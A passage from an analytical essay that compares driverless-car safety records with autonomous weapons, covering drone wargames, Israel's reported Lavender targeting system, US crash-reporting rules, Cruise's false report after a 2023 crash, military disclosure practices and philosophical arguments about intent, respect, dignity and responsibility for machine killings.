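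He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to an invented crisis in which a hostile country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told that it was an unarmed drone, and three that it was a plane whose four crew members had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, and an officer on one of them said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The other three teams all recommended strikes, and an officer on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of those three also wanted to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

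Seven games are far too few for statistics, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

The games measured how an army responds to losing an unarmed aircraft. They provide no evidence about how a country responds when a drone kills its people, which is the case that matters most for autonomous weapons. Restraint may also encourage the other side to shoot down drones. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to do so when they expected no retaliation.

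His later book, *The Remote Revolution*, combines the two effects. Countries use force in a wider range of situations because drones make it cheaper, but the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. He also warns of a "moral hazard", because leaders who think of drones as cheap may seek more confrontations. If drones doubled the number of confrontations but made each one half as likely to become a war, the number of wars would stay the same. Nobody has measured the two effects well enough to say which is larger.

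Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. In one wargame, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This suggests a new danger, that other drones could fire back before a leader can decide to ignore the loss of one.

### Lavender

Once a war has begun, the number of strikes depends less on public opinion than on how quickly an army can find targets. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the Israeli military struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza in the roughly ten weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It selected many of them using the Gospel, an AI system that recommends buildings to strike. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that, according to Israeli officers, such tools produce as many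 targets in days as the army used to produce in a year.

Another system, Lavender, recommends people as targets. Abraham (2024) described it in *Lavender*, an April article for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. Lavender learns what known militants have in common, such as their contacts or how often they change phones. It then gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

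The officers reported the following figures for the first weeks of the war:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.
- About 10% of them were not members of Hamas's military wing, judging by a check of several hundred names.
- One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.
- The army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander.

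The Israeli military denies much of this. It told the Guardian that the supposed system is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

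The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology. The numbers are harder to verify because they come from anonymous officers, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check them without access to the army's systems. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the officers' account of the 20-second checks.

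### A modest error rate and a long list

If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army listed only a few dozen senior militants as people it could bomb at home. Several officers discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises the Guardian's interviews with the same sources.

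Suppose the older process produced 50 names and got ten wrong, an error rate of 20%. Lavender would then have halved the error rate but produced 370 times as many wrong names. To keep the number of wrong names at ten, it would have had to make only one error in every 3,700 names. Not every name led to an attack, so these are not counts of deaths.

The true error rate may also have been higher than 10%. Officers checked the sample before they approved wide use of the system, but on days when they ran short of targets, they lowered the score at which it marked someone as suspicious. The system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers, and the earlier sample could not show how often it erred at the lower threshold.

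Brief reviews made the long list usable. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could approve 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same list would take about 18 years full-time. Lavender helped to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets that the head of Unit 8200 had complained about in a 2021 book.

But people decided what to do with the extra capacity. They chose to target the lowest ranks, to attack people at home with their families, and to use unguided bombs on junior militants because precise ones were expensive. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

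Those choices can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 suspected militants at home, 100 of them wrongly identified, and each strike kills the target and five civilians. The 100 mistaken strikes kill 600 civilians, including the misidentified targets, and the 900 correct ones kill 4,500. A perfect classifier would prevent the 600 deaths, but preventing most of the 4,500 would require a different policy on bombing homes.

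Lavender is also not an autonomous weapon, as Human Rights Watch notes. It is better evidence of what happens when finding targets takes little human effort than of what happens when a machine fires by itself. With an autonomous drone, both finding targets and firing on them would take little effort.

The same officers' accounts also suggest how a better weapon could add targets. They said the army would not attack a junior militant who lived in a high-rise, because that required an expensive bomb that destroys only one floor. A cheap, precise drone would save lives in low buildings by doing less damage than an unguided bomb. But it would also make the militant in the high-rise worth attacking, which would expose the people near him to a new risk.

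One officer defended Lavender with an argument much like Arkin's, saying he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". The machine acted coldly, he said, "and that made it easier." A machine's lack of anger may well improve individual judgments, but it could also increase the number of attacks if it makes killing easier to approve.

### When more strikes save lives

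More strikes can kill fewer civilians if the army also switches to less destructive weapons. Suppose an army replaces 500 large bombs, each of which kills two civilians on average, with 2,000 small drones that kill an average of one civilian per five strikes. It carries out four times as many strikes, but civilian deaths fall from 1,000 to 400. In Gaza, however, the officers said that having more targets led the army to use cheaper, less precise bombs.

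A faster campaign might also end a war sooner. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes a month and each kills one civilian on average, 12,000 civilians die in a year-long war. If the army strikes twice as often and wins in four months, 8,000 die, and civilians suffer eight fewer months of hunger, disease and enemy attacks. This is the best argument for accepting more strikes, but it holds only if the additional targets affect the outcome. Attacks on leaders, ammunition or rocket launchers may shorten a war, but attacks on thousands of the lowest-ranking fighters, whom one of Abraham's sources called "garbage targets", probably do less. The Israeli offensive was still going on nearly a year after it began, though nobody can say how long it would have lasted with fewer strikes.

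The Israeli military has also said that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties while finding targets faster. Even if each strike kills fewer civilians, finding targets faster could allow more strikes and so contribute to more deaths in total. RUSI judges that the army's use of AI in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy.

### Limits on travel and on force

Travel takes time, which limits how much of it people want. Someone who spends an hour a day in a car would have to spend more than five and a half hours a day in one to cancel out Waymo's reduction in injury crashes. Empty cars take up nobody's time, but they still cost money to run and add to traffic, which discourages further trips. The person who orders an extra trip also pays for it and bears some of its risk.

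The use of force has limits too, including the supply of weapons, the number of enemy fighters and what the public and allies will tolerate. But an army can raise some of these limits by building cheaper drones or lowering the score at which a targeting system counts a person as a fighter. The enemy may also respond to more strikes with more of its own. The civilians put at risk by an additional strike have no say in the decision and receive no benefit that would make them accept the risk.

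A human-control mandate can save lives even if people err more often than machines, because careful review limits the number of attacks. Suppose officers have time to properly review and attack 1,000 targets a month, 4% of them wrongfully, while an autonomous system attacks 5,000, 2% of them wrongfully. The officers make 40 wrongful attacks and the system makes 100. The army also attacks far fewer lawful targets under the mandate, so more civilians could die if those targets were about to kill them. The mandate's effect on deaths depends on how much time and information it requires for each decision, because a 20-second check would hardly limit the number of attacks.

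## Can outsiders check how the machines perform in use?

Outsiders can check most of Waymo's safety record, because US companies have to report driverless crashes to the government and the government publishes the reports. No army is known to publish anything comparable about its weapons. Outsiders would therefore have to rely largely on an army's own account to judge whether its autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

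### What car companies must report

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The companies named in the order, currently 106, must report a crash if an automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The duty begins when they hear of the crash from any source, even a news story they have not verified. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking allegedly makes another driver hit a wall. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

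NHTSA has amended the order three times. The original version required a report on the most serious crashes within one day and another after ten days, as NHTSA (2021) explained. The 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes, according to Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*. The current version, in force since June 2025, has no one-day reports and sets these deadlines for driverless cars:

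| What happened in the crash | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag fired, or a vehicle needed towing | Within five days |
| Damage of more than $1,000, or less if the driverless car crashed alone or ran into something | By the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle ran into the driverless car | Never, unless the first row applies |

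Light bumps have been exempt from reporting since 2025, so the total number of reports could fall even if the cars drove no better. The exemption may also leave out a few injuries. As NHTSA describes the rules, companies don't seem to have to report a light bump that gives a passenger a sore neck if the passenger doesn't go to hospital. However, Waymo says on its safety page that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury.

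NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month. Companies may ask it to withhold only the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash, so they cannot keep injuries out of the published data. NHTSA removes the exact date. The form had no zip code field from June 2025 until that September, so crashes from that summer lack a zip code even in Waymo's own, more detailed files. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns data users that companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive.

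In 2026 NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification to its reporting order. It explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order exists to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that verification would delay the reports. NHTSA already checks the reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, and can demand more information when it investigates. The current order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. In June 2026, however, it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed programme under which companies would have disclosed more in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards, according to Crowell (2026).

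### How to recompute Waymo's results

Waymo voluntarily supplies what the federal files lack. Its safety page offers downloads that let an outsider repeat the comparison in four steps:

1. Take Waymo's list of crashes, look up each one in the federal files by its report number, and check that the injuries and airbags match.
2. Count the crashes of one kind and divide by the miles in a second file.
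3. Work out the human rate from a third file, which divides each city into small map squares and gives the human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles in each.
4. Compare the two rates with the results that Waymo publishes.

Waymo's headline figures are consistent with each other. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles works out to about 182 crashes over 271.3 million miles. The human rate of 3.77 works out to about 1,023. The difference is 841, the number of injury crashes Waymo says it avoided.

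Outsiders cannot measure how many miles Waymo's cars drive. But its injury rate would be as high as the human rate only if the cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the reported 271 million, and an exaggeration that large would be hard to hide. California has also begun to require companies that carry passengers to report their mileage. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026, according to *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

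A careless reader can still misread the federal files. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. As a result, Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes listed under "None" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. The companies also write the crash descriptions, which can omit important facts. At least 7.5% of the descriptions of injury crashes didn't mention the injury, and at least 17.9% of the descriptions of airbag crashes didn't mention the airbag. In 26 crashes, the damage data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model that read only the descriptions identified this in seven. Anyone who relies on the descriptions will probably underestimate how often the automated car struck the other vehicle.

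### Failures that are not crashes

A driverless car can endanger people without hitting anything. Reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses continued even after the company's school-bus recall. In November 2026, federal regulators were investigating nearly 2,900 cars to find out whether the software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In July, NHTSA told companies to stop their cars from blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

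Such events enter the federal crash files only if someone crashes. California's regulators had learned of stranded driverless cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In December 2025, for example, traffic signals failed during a power cut in San Francisco and Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Since April 2026, state rules have required companies to report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver to move it. Companies must state how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once, which would show when one fault had affected many cars.

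In exchange, California stopped requiring companies to report disengagements, the occasions when the automated system failed or a test driver had to take over.

### What Cruise left out

The federal order depends on companies telling the truth, which Cruise did not do after its taxi hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its owner General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some of those about to brief officials. Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

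Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise said that the taxi had dragged the woman. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended just before the taxi hit her.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. But its written report left out the dragging, even though the form required details of what happened after the crash. Its ten-day report did not correct the omission. California's DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and Cruise never got it back. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California,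 in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The lawyers Cruise hired reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, though no regulators. They criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2024) but concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. An inquiry commissioned by a machine's owner can collect excellent evidence and still reach a milder conclusion than prosecutors do.

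Cruise could not hide for long that its car had dragged a pedestrian, because San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had watched the full video the day after the crash. The DMV could also punish the company by taking away its permit. If a hunting drone attacks a farmer behind enemy lines, the army may have the only recording, if any survives, and no outside regulator can ground the army's drones.

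### What armies disclose

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The treaty does not require governments to publish these reviews. The reviews also take place before the weapon is used. A review might reasonably find that a drone that searches for human targets is lawful within certain limits, but it could not show how often the drone attacks farmers once in use.

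Test results come closer to showing how the machines perform in use. In the United States, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has assessed major weapons since the 1980s and reports to both Congress and the Pentagon's leaders. It publishes an annual report but keeps many details from the public. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half.

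After an accident, outsiders usually get a summary at most. Britain published one on the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The Pentagon had not released its investigation of the Minab school strike almost seven months afterwards. The top US general at first called the Kabul drone strike of 2021 "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the strike, a week after The New York Times had used security-camera footage and interviews to retrace the last day of an aid worker killed in it. Reporters would have had much less chance of doing this in a village on the front line than in a capital city.

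A 2017 US law requires the Pentagon to report each year on operations that killed or injured civilians. The report on 2021, which included the Kabul strike, was due in May 2022 but came out that September. The law requires dates, places and estimated casualties, but not the number of attacks by each type of weapon, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the report. The estimates also depend on the military's own investigations, which missed most of the civilian deaths that Khan and Gopal found in Iraq.

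In 2022 the Pentagon began hiring specialists to prevent and investigate civilian harm, and Congress wrote their new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. In 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the centre, and deep staff cuts followed, including at Central Command before the Minab strike. Such cuts can make a weapon's record look better because fewer people are looking for its errors.

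### What an army has good reason to hide

An army has to conceal the exact conditions in which its weapons fail, at least until developers have fixed the fault, because an enemy could recreate those conditions. It also has to conceal a drone's sensors and software version.

Totals are much less sensitive. An enemy could not learn how to deceive a drone from how many attacks it made in a year and how many were wrongful. Very detailed totals could still help the enemy. If an army published monthly error rates for each district, and the rate in one jumped from 1% to 6%, the enemy there would know that its latest trick had worked. Annual figures for a whole campaign would mostly avoid this.

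An army usually cannot keep the deaths it causes secret from the enemy, because the victims' neighbours know who died. A 2009 executive order forbids US officials to classify information in order to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment. But officials decide what to classify, and outsiders can rarely see enough to challenge their decisions.

### Why a private record is not enough

Legislators, other governments and civilians would give up a safeguard if they accepted the argument from cars, so they need a reason to believe that the weapon errs less than soldiers do. The army making that claim wants to use the weapon, decides what counts as an error, and does not suffer the consequences if the claim is wrong. Its secret records may still be accurate, and if the weapon does err less, a rule against it may lead to more deaths, even if nobody outside the army can confirm the claim.

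A calculation with invented figures shows how weak such a claim can be as evidence. Suppose that half of all new autonomous weapons err less than soldiers. The army announces a better record for 90% of those, but also for 60% of the weapons that are no better, because it misses victims or counts generously. Someone who hears an announcement should then raise their estimate of the chance that the weapon is better from 50% to only 60%. If independent evaluators cut false announcements from 60% to 10% of the weapons that are no better, an announcement would raise the estimate to 90%.

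Armies hide their soldiers' mistakes too, as defenders of autonomous weapons can point out. That is a good reason to open human strikes to inspection as well, but not a reason to remove the soldier, because outsiders cannot tell which error rate is lower when both records are hidden. A soldier who witnesses a crime can also report it, which software can do only if someone has designed it to.

A drone should be easier to check than a soldier in one respect, because it could record every image its classifier processed and the score assigned to each person. A soldier may barely remember a decision that took half a second. The evidence against Cruise came from its own taxi's cameras. An army that wanted outsiders to trust its drones could therefore give them better evidence than it has had about its soldiers' decisions.

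California ties its safeguards for self-driving cars to their driving record. Under its 2026 rules, a company must test an ordinary self-driving car for 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can get a permit to test without one. That distance is far too short to prove that the car is safe, but the company must keep reporting on its cars' performance afterwards. If they perform badly, the Department of Motor Vehicles can shrink the fleet, restrict its hours or require a person in the car again.

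### Ways to check a secret record

Outsiders with security clearances can inspect material that is closed to the public. In 1990 three physicists led by Sidney Drell examined the safety of US nuclear weapons for the House Armed Services Committee. With access to secret information, they published a report that criticised particular weapons without revealing their designs. A similar panel could choose drone attacks at random, study the recordings, send people to the sites where possible, and publish only the error rate and its margin of uncertainty. The staff cuts at the testing office show why the panel would need a budget and access that the Pentagon could not cut off. Civilians in the country under attack might still distrust a panel chosen by the attacker's legislature, so including members from a neutral body would help.

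The panel would also need to know that nobody had altered or deleted the recordings. An army could compute a short code, called a hash, from each recording and immediately deposit it with an outside body. The hash reveals nothing useful about the images, but if anyone later changes the recording, the two will no longer match. If every drone also has a serial number and the outside body holds the full list, it can tell when a recording is missing. These measures cannot recover a recording when jamming stops a drone from transmitting before it destroys itself, and they cannot establish who the dead person was. When someone proposed a similar log for driverless cars, NHTSA replied that such design requirements fell outside its reporting order.

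After a serious crash, the US Air Force conducts a confidential safety investigation, in which witnesses can speak freely, and a separate accident investigation, whose report it normally makes public. An army could likewise keep the technical inquiry into a drone's error secret but publish an account of who died and whether the drone chose the wrong target. It could release the technical findings later, once it had retired the software and confirmed that newer versions did not share the fault. But with this delay, the public would always be judging an older weapon than the one in use.

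Legislatures can demand reports that the public never sees. The US defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report periodically to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Senate committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027 would go further by requiring records of how weapons selected targets and a repository of failures and near misses. It would require more of the Pentagon on near misses than NHTSA requires of Waymo. But nobody could calculate an error rate from the repository unless the Pentagon also counted the attacks that went right, and there would be little reason to trust that rate unless someone outside the Pentagon could inspect the entries.

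These proposals were not yet law in late October 2026. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the bill.

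## Is an intended killing comparable with an accidental road death?

A driverless car that kills someone has failed at its task, but an autonomous weapon that kills someone may have succeeded. This is the main objection to the argument's fourth premise, that the deaths are morally comparable. A low death toll is good evidence that a driverless car works well, but it cannot settle whether a machine should be given the decision to kill people.

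A safer car also leaves more people alive, but a more accurate weapon may not. Suppose that each of the 1,000 engagements in the earlier example kills one person. The soldiers then kill 960 fighters and 40 civilians, and the autonomous weapon kills 980 fighters and 20 civilians, so 1,000 people die either way. The weapon kills fewer civilians by mistake, but it also kills 980 fighters deliberately, and self-driving cars cause no comparable deaths.

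### Intending a death and foreseeing one

Many philosophers think it matters whether a person intends a death or only foresees it. They often explain the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine allows an act that causes harm if the person does not intend the harm as a goal or as a means, and if the good achieved is important enough to justify the harm.

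Suppose two pilots each drop a bomb that kills ten children. One attacks an ammunition factory, knowing that the blast will reach the school next door. The other attacks the school, hoping that the grieving workers will stop making ammunition. If the children survived, the first pilot's plan would still work, but the second's would fail. The second pilot therefore intends the deaths, and the doctrine of double effect forbids that attack whatever it achieves. It may permit the first attack if destroying the factory is important enough.

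An army that sends out hunting drones needs someone to die for its plan to work, while a company that runs driverless taxis does not, even though it can predict that its taxis will eventually kill someone.

Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, and both bombings kill ten children. They have no reason to treat an intended death as worse than an accidental one, so they can easily accept the fourth premise. The objection is aimed at everyone else, including most writers in the just war tradition, from which the modern laws of war partly come.

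### Three kinds of death in war

An attack may kill a fighter who is a lawful target, a civilian mistaken for a fighter, or a civilian near a real target. The argument from cars is mostly about mistaken identity. Its supporters do not count the deaths of fighters as errors, and better identification does little to protect civilians near a real target, because the commander has already accepted the risk to them. About half of the deadly strikes in Khan and Gopal's Iraq survey had no ISIS target nearby, so better identification could probably have prevented only that half.

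Better target identification might not have prevented the deaths of three civilians in Ukraine in the summer of 2026. The New York Times reported that an AI-guided Russian drone had killed them. In Jacobin's interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Robert Sparrow explains that the drone's designers had built it to recognise propane tanks, and that someone had launched it towards a petrol station. He doubts that it was fully autonomous, since people had chosen what it would attack and roughly where. If the drone hit the tanks it was built to recognise, it identified its target correctly, and a drone with a perfect classifier would have killed the same three people.

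Killings caused by mistaken identity are harder to classify. When a soldier shoots a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle, the death is an accident in that the soldier never meant to kill a farmer. But the soldier did mean to kill the person he aimed at, whereas a driver who fails to see a pedestrian does not mean to hit anyone.

This makes the farmer's death less like a road death, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer soldiers to machines, because a soldier and a drone both select the farmer as a target and kill him. An opponent of autonomous weapons also has to explain why the decision is worse when a machine makes it.

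The doctrine of double effect might even favour autonomous weapons. A commander who launches a hunting drone intends it to kill fighters. If tests show that 2% of its attacks will be mistaken, the commander foresees that some farmers will die but does not intend to kill any of them, and the drone presumably has no intentions. When the drone mistakes a farmer for a fighter, then, nobody intends to kill that man, whereas a soldier who shot him by the same mistake would. Critics of autonomous weapons see this absence of intent as the problem, because a man has died without anyone deciding that he should.

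### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

In 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave one explanation of why a machine's decision is worse. They imagined a sociopath who joins the army in a just war. He obeys every rule about civilians and takes no pleasure in killing, but other people's suffering never counts for him as a reason to hold back. They thought anyone troubled by sending this man to fight should be troubled by autonomous weapons too.

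Just war theory requires leaders to go to war for the right reasons, and Purves and his colleagues extend this requirement to every decision to kill in battle. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. A machine without beliefs and desires cannot act for the right reasons, even if it always picks the right target.

Driverless cars might fail the same test, since a car may have to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) reports that Purves and his two colleagues replied that cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely make lethal decisions, while weapons would make them all the time. If the argument still ruled out driverless cars, the three philosophers were prepared to accept that, because they thought any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should meet a high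 standard.

A hunting drone makes a lethal decision every time it attacks. Waymo's cars, by contrast, would have chosen between victims only about once in 90 million miles, even if every crash that killed or seriously injured someone had involved such a choice.

Dombrovszki objects that fighters are lawful targets, so the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, which makes weapons look much more like cars. But this assumes that it is permissible for a machine to decide to kill a fighter, which Purves and his colleagues dispute. Dombrovszki's reply about the purpose of the weapons is stronger. He argues that an army fighting a just war uses them to protect innocent people, which is a good purpose too. He also argues that in an army the commander's intentions matter, and that the soldier's might not.

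Soldiers often kill out of fear or revenge, or without considering their reasons. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so the objection "cuts both ways", as Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (Journal of Applied Philosophy, 2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for bad reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones.

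Schieman (2024), who teaches at West Point, defends the soldiers in *LAWS and the Law*. He points out that those who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the laws require, and he considers this understanding a moral achievement even when they use it poorly. It has practical value when it leads a soldier to refuse an unlawful order, but such a refusal saves civilians, so a fair comparison of error rates would already include it. The understanding seems to be worth little to a farmer whom a soldier shoots in revenge.

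Mines and homing missiles can't act for reasons either, and people usually hold whoever laid or fired them responsible. Sparrow told Jacobin that a modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that some mines count vehicles so that none explodes until a whole column is inside the minefield. He finds it hard to get very worried about them. If a newer mine doesn't explode under a farmer's tractor, its inability to act for good reasons is a poor argument for going back to older mines.

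In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. He holds that they make no real decisions and only carry out conditional orders that people programmed into them. This describes a mine well but a trained classifier less well, because the classifier's developers may be unable to say under what conditions it will label someone a fighter.

### A permission that soldiers give only to each other

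Skerker and colleagues raise a different objection that does not depend on soldiers having good motives. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on opposite sides can kill each other without wronging each other. They explain this as an exchange in which people who join an army give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers and, in return, gain permission to attack them.

But people can give this permission only to someone who has duties of their own and understands what a life is worth. Skerker and colleagues think a machine cannot understand this, because it does not fear death or care about any projects of its own. The enemy commander cannot pass the permission on to a machine either, just as an accountant allowed to read a client's financial records may not send them to another firm.

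If this is right, the weapon's error rate hardly matters, because every person it kills is wronged. In the example of 1,000 engagements, the soldiers wrong 40 people, while using the machine wrongs all 1,000.

Skerker and colleagues accept, however, that an unsophisticated weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so their objection applies only to sophisticated ones. Oddly, the objection might then not apply to a crude drone that often hit farmers, even though it would apply to one that reliably followed the laws of war. The exchange is also a model of what soldiers would agree to rather than an actual promise, and they might well agree to let enemy commanders use a machine that spared the wounded more reliably than people do.

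### Sparrow on respect

Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), accepts more of the case for autonomous weapons than most of their critics do. He thinks machines might identify ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area more reliably than people can. But he denies that performing better than soldiers is enough, because nobody could justify deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. He suggests the right standard is perfection, because soldiers can always refrain from deliberately attacking civilians. The philosopher Don Howard sides with Ronald Arkin against this view. He writes that a machine has to do better than the average soldier but need not be morally perfect (*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

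Sparrow is right about murder and negligence. But a soldier who makes an honest mistake at dusk, after taking reasonable care, could not have avoided it. Any commander who sends out a patrol knows that soldiers make such mistakes. A standard of perfection would therefore forbid the patrol as well as the drone, so it is no reason to prefer the patrol.

Sparrow's main argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war you must treat the people you attack as people. If a machine chooses the victim, no human seems to relate to him as a person. Sparrow himself raises a strong objection to this argument. An officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates probably does not know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever sets it off. If the people who use those weapons can respect their victims in Nagel's sense, so can a commander who launches a drone.

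Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what expresses contempt depends partly on what a society thinks. Surveys have found strong public hostility to robots that kill people, so he argues that using them is disrespectful for now. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer", but believes it still justifies a treaty banning them.

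Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, answer that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They think using autonomous weapons is consistent with respect if an army can expect to kill fewer civilians that way. Skerker and colleagues add that weapons people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do.

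Conventions also change. If hunting drones became common and clearly spared civilians, people might come to see them as no more disrespectful than missiles, and Sparrow's objection would lose its basis. Public hostility is a fair reason for caution, but a weak one compared with the lives a better weapon would save.

Sparrow also argued, with Mark Howard, that human driving should be illegal once machines drive more safely. He can consistently hold both views. Nobody on a road is a target, so replacing a driver with a machine disrespects no one and removes an unnecessary risk. But the farmer in the field, like a pedestrian, has done nothing to make himself a target, and using soldiers exposes him to an avoidable risk if an available machine would make fewer mistakes. Sparrow therefore has to hold that respect for the people an army attacks can outweigh the lives of those it attacks by mistake,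 and he does not say how many lives.

### Dignity

Some critics hold that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report that leaving the decision to a machine removes the moment when a person might deliberate and hold back. The philosopher Peter Asaro compares the decision to kill with a legal judgment. According to Skerker and colleagues, he argues that the right to due process includes a chance to question the rules and appeal to human understanding, which no automatic procedure can provide.

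A farmer watched by a drone presumably cares more about surviving than about who or what decides whether to strike. Sparrow doubts that such preferences justify much, since civilians would be choosing between two threats they did nothing to cause. But the preferences are still evidence of what matters to the people whose dignity is at stake. Few deaths in war are dignified, whether by shellfire or by machine gun. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* asks whether dehumanising war would be bad if it reduced cruelty and pain.

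Asaro's comparison with a court works best for planned killings. If officials have days to decide whether to bomb a named man at home, they can question the evidence against him and consider whether the rule should apply in his case. Soldiers in a firefight cannot do this, and neither can a gunner shelling a distant trench. The dignity argument is therefore stronger against a system that automatically approves a list of names than against a drone over a front line.

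### Who answers for the machine's mistakes?

Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, concluded that nobody could fairly face trial for the machine's act. The programmers designed the weapon to learn, so neither they nor the commander who launched it could predict what it would do, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so an army should not use a weapon that leaves this "responsibility gap".

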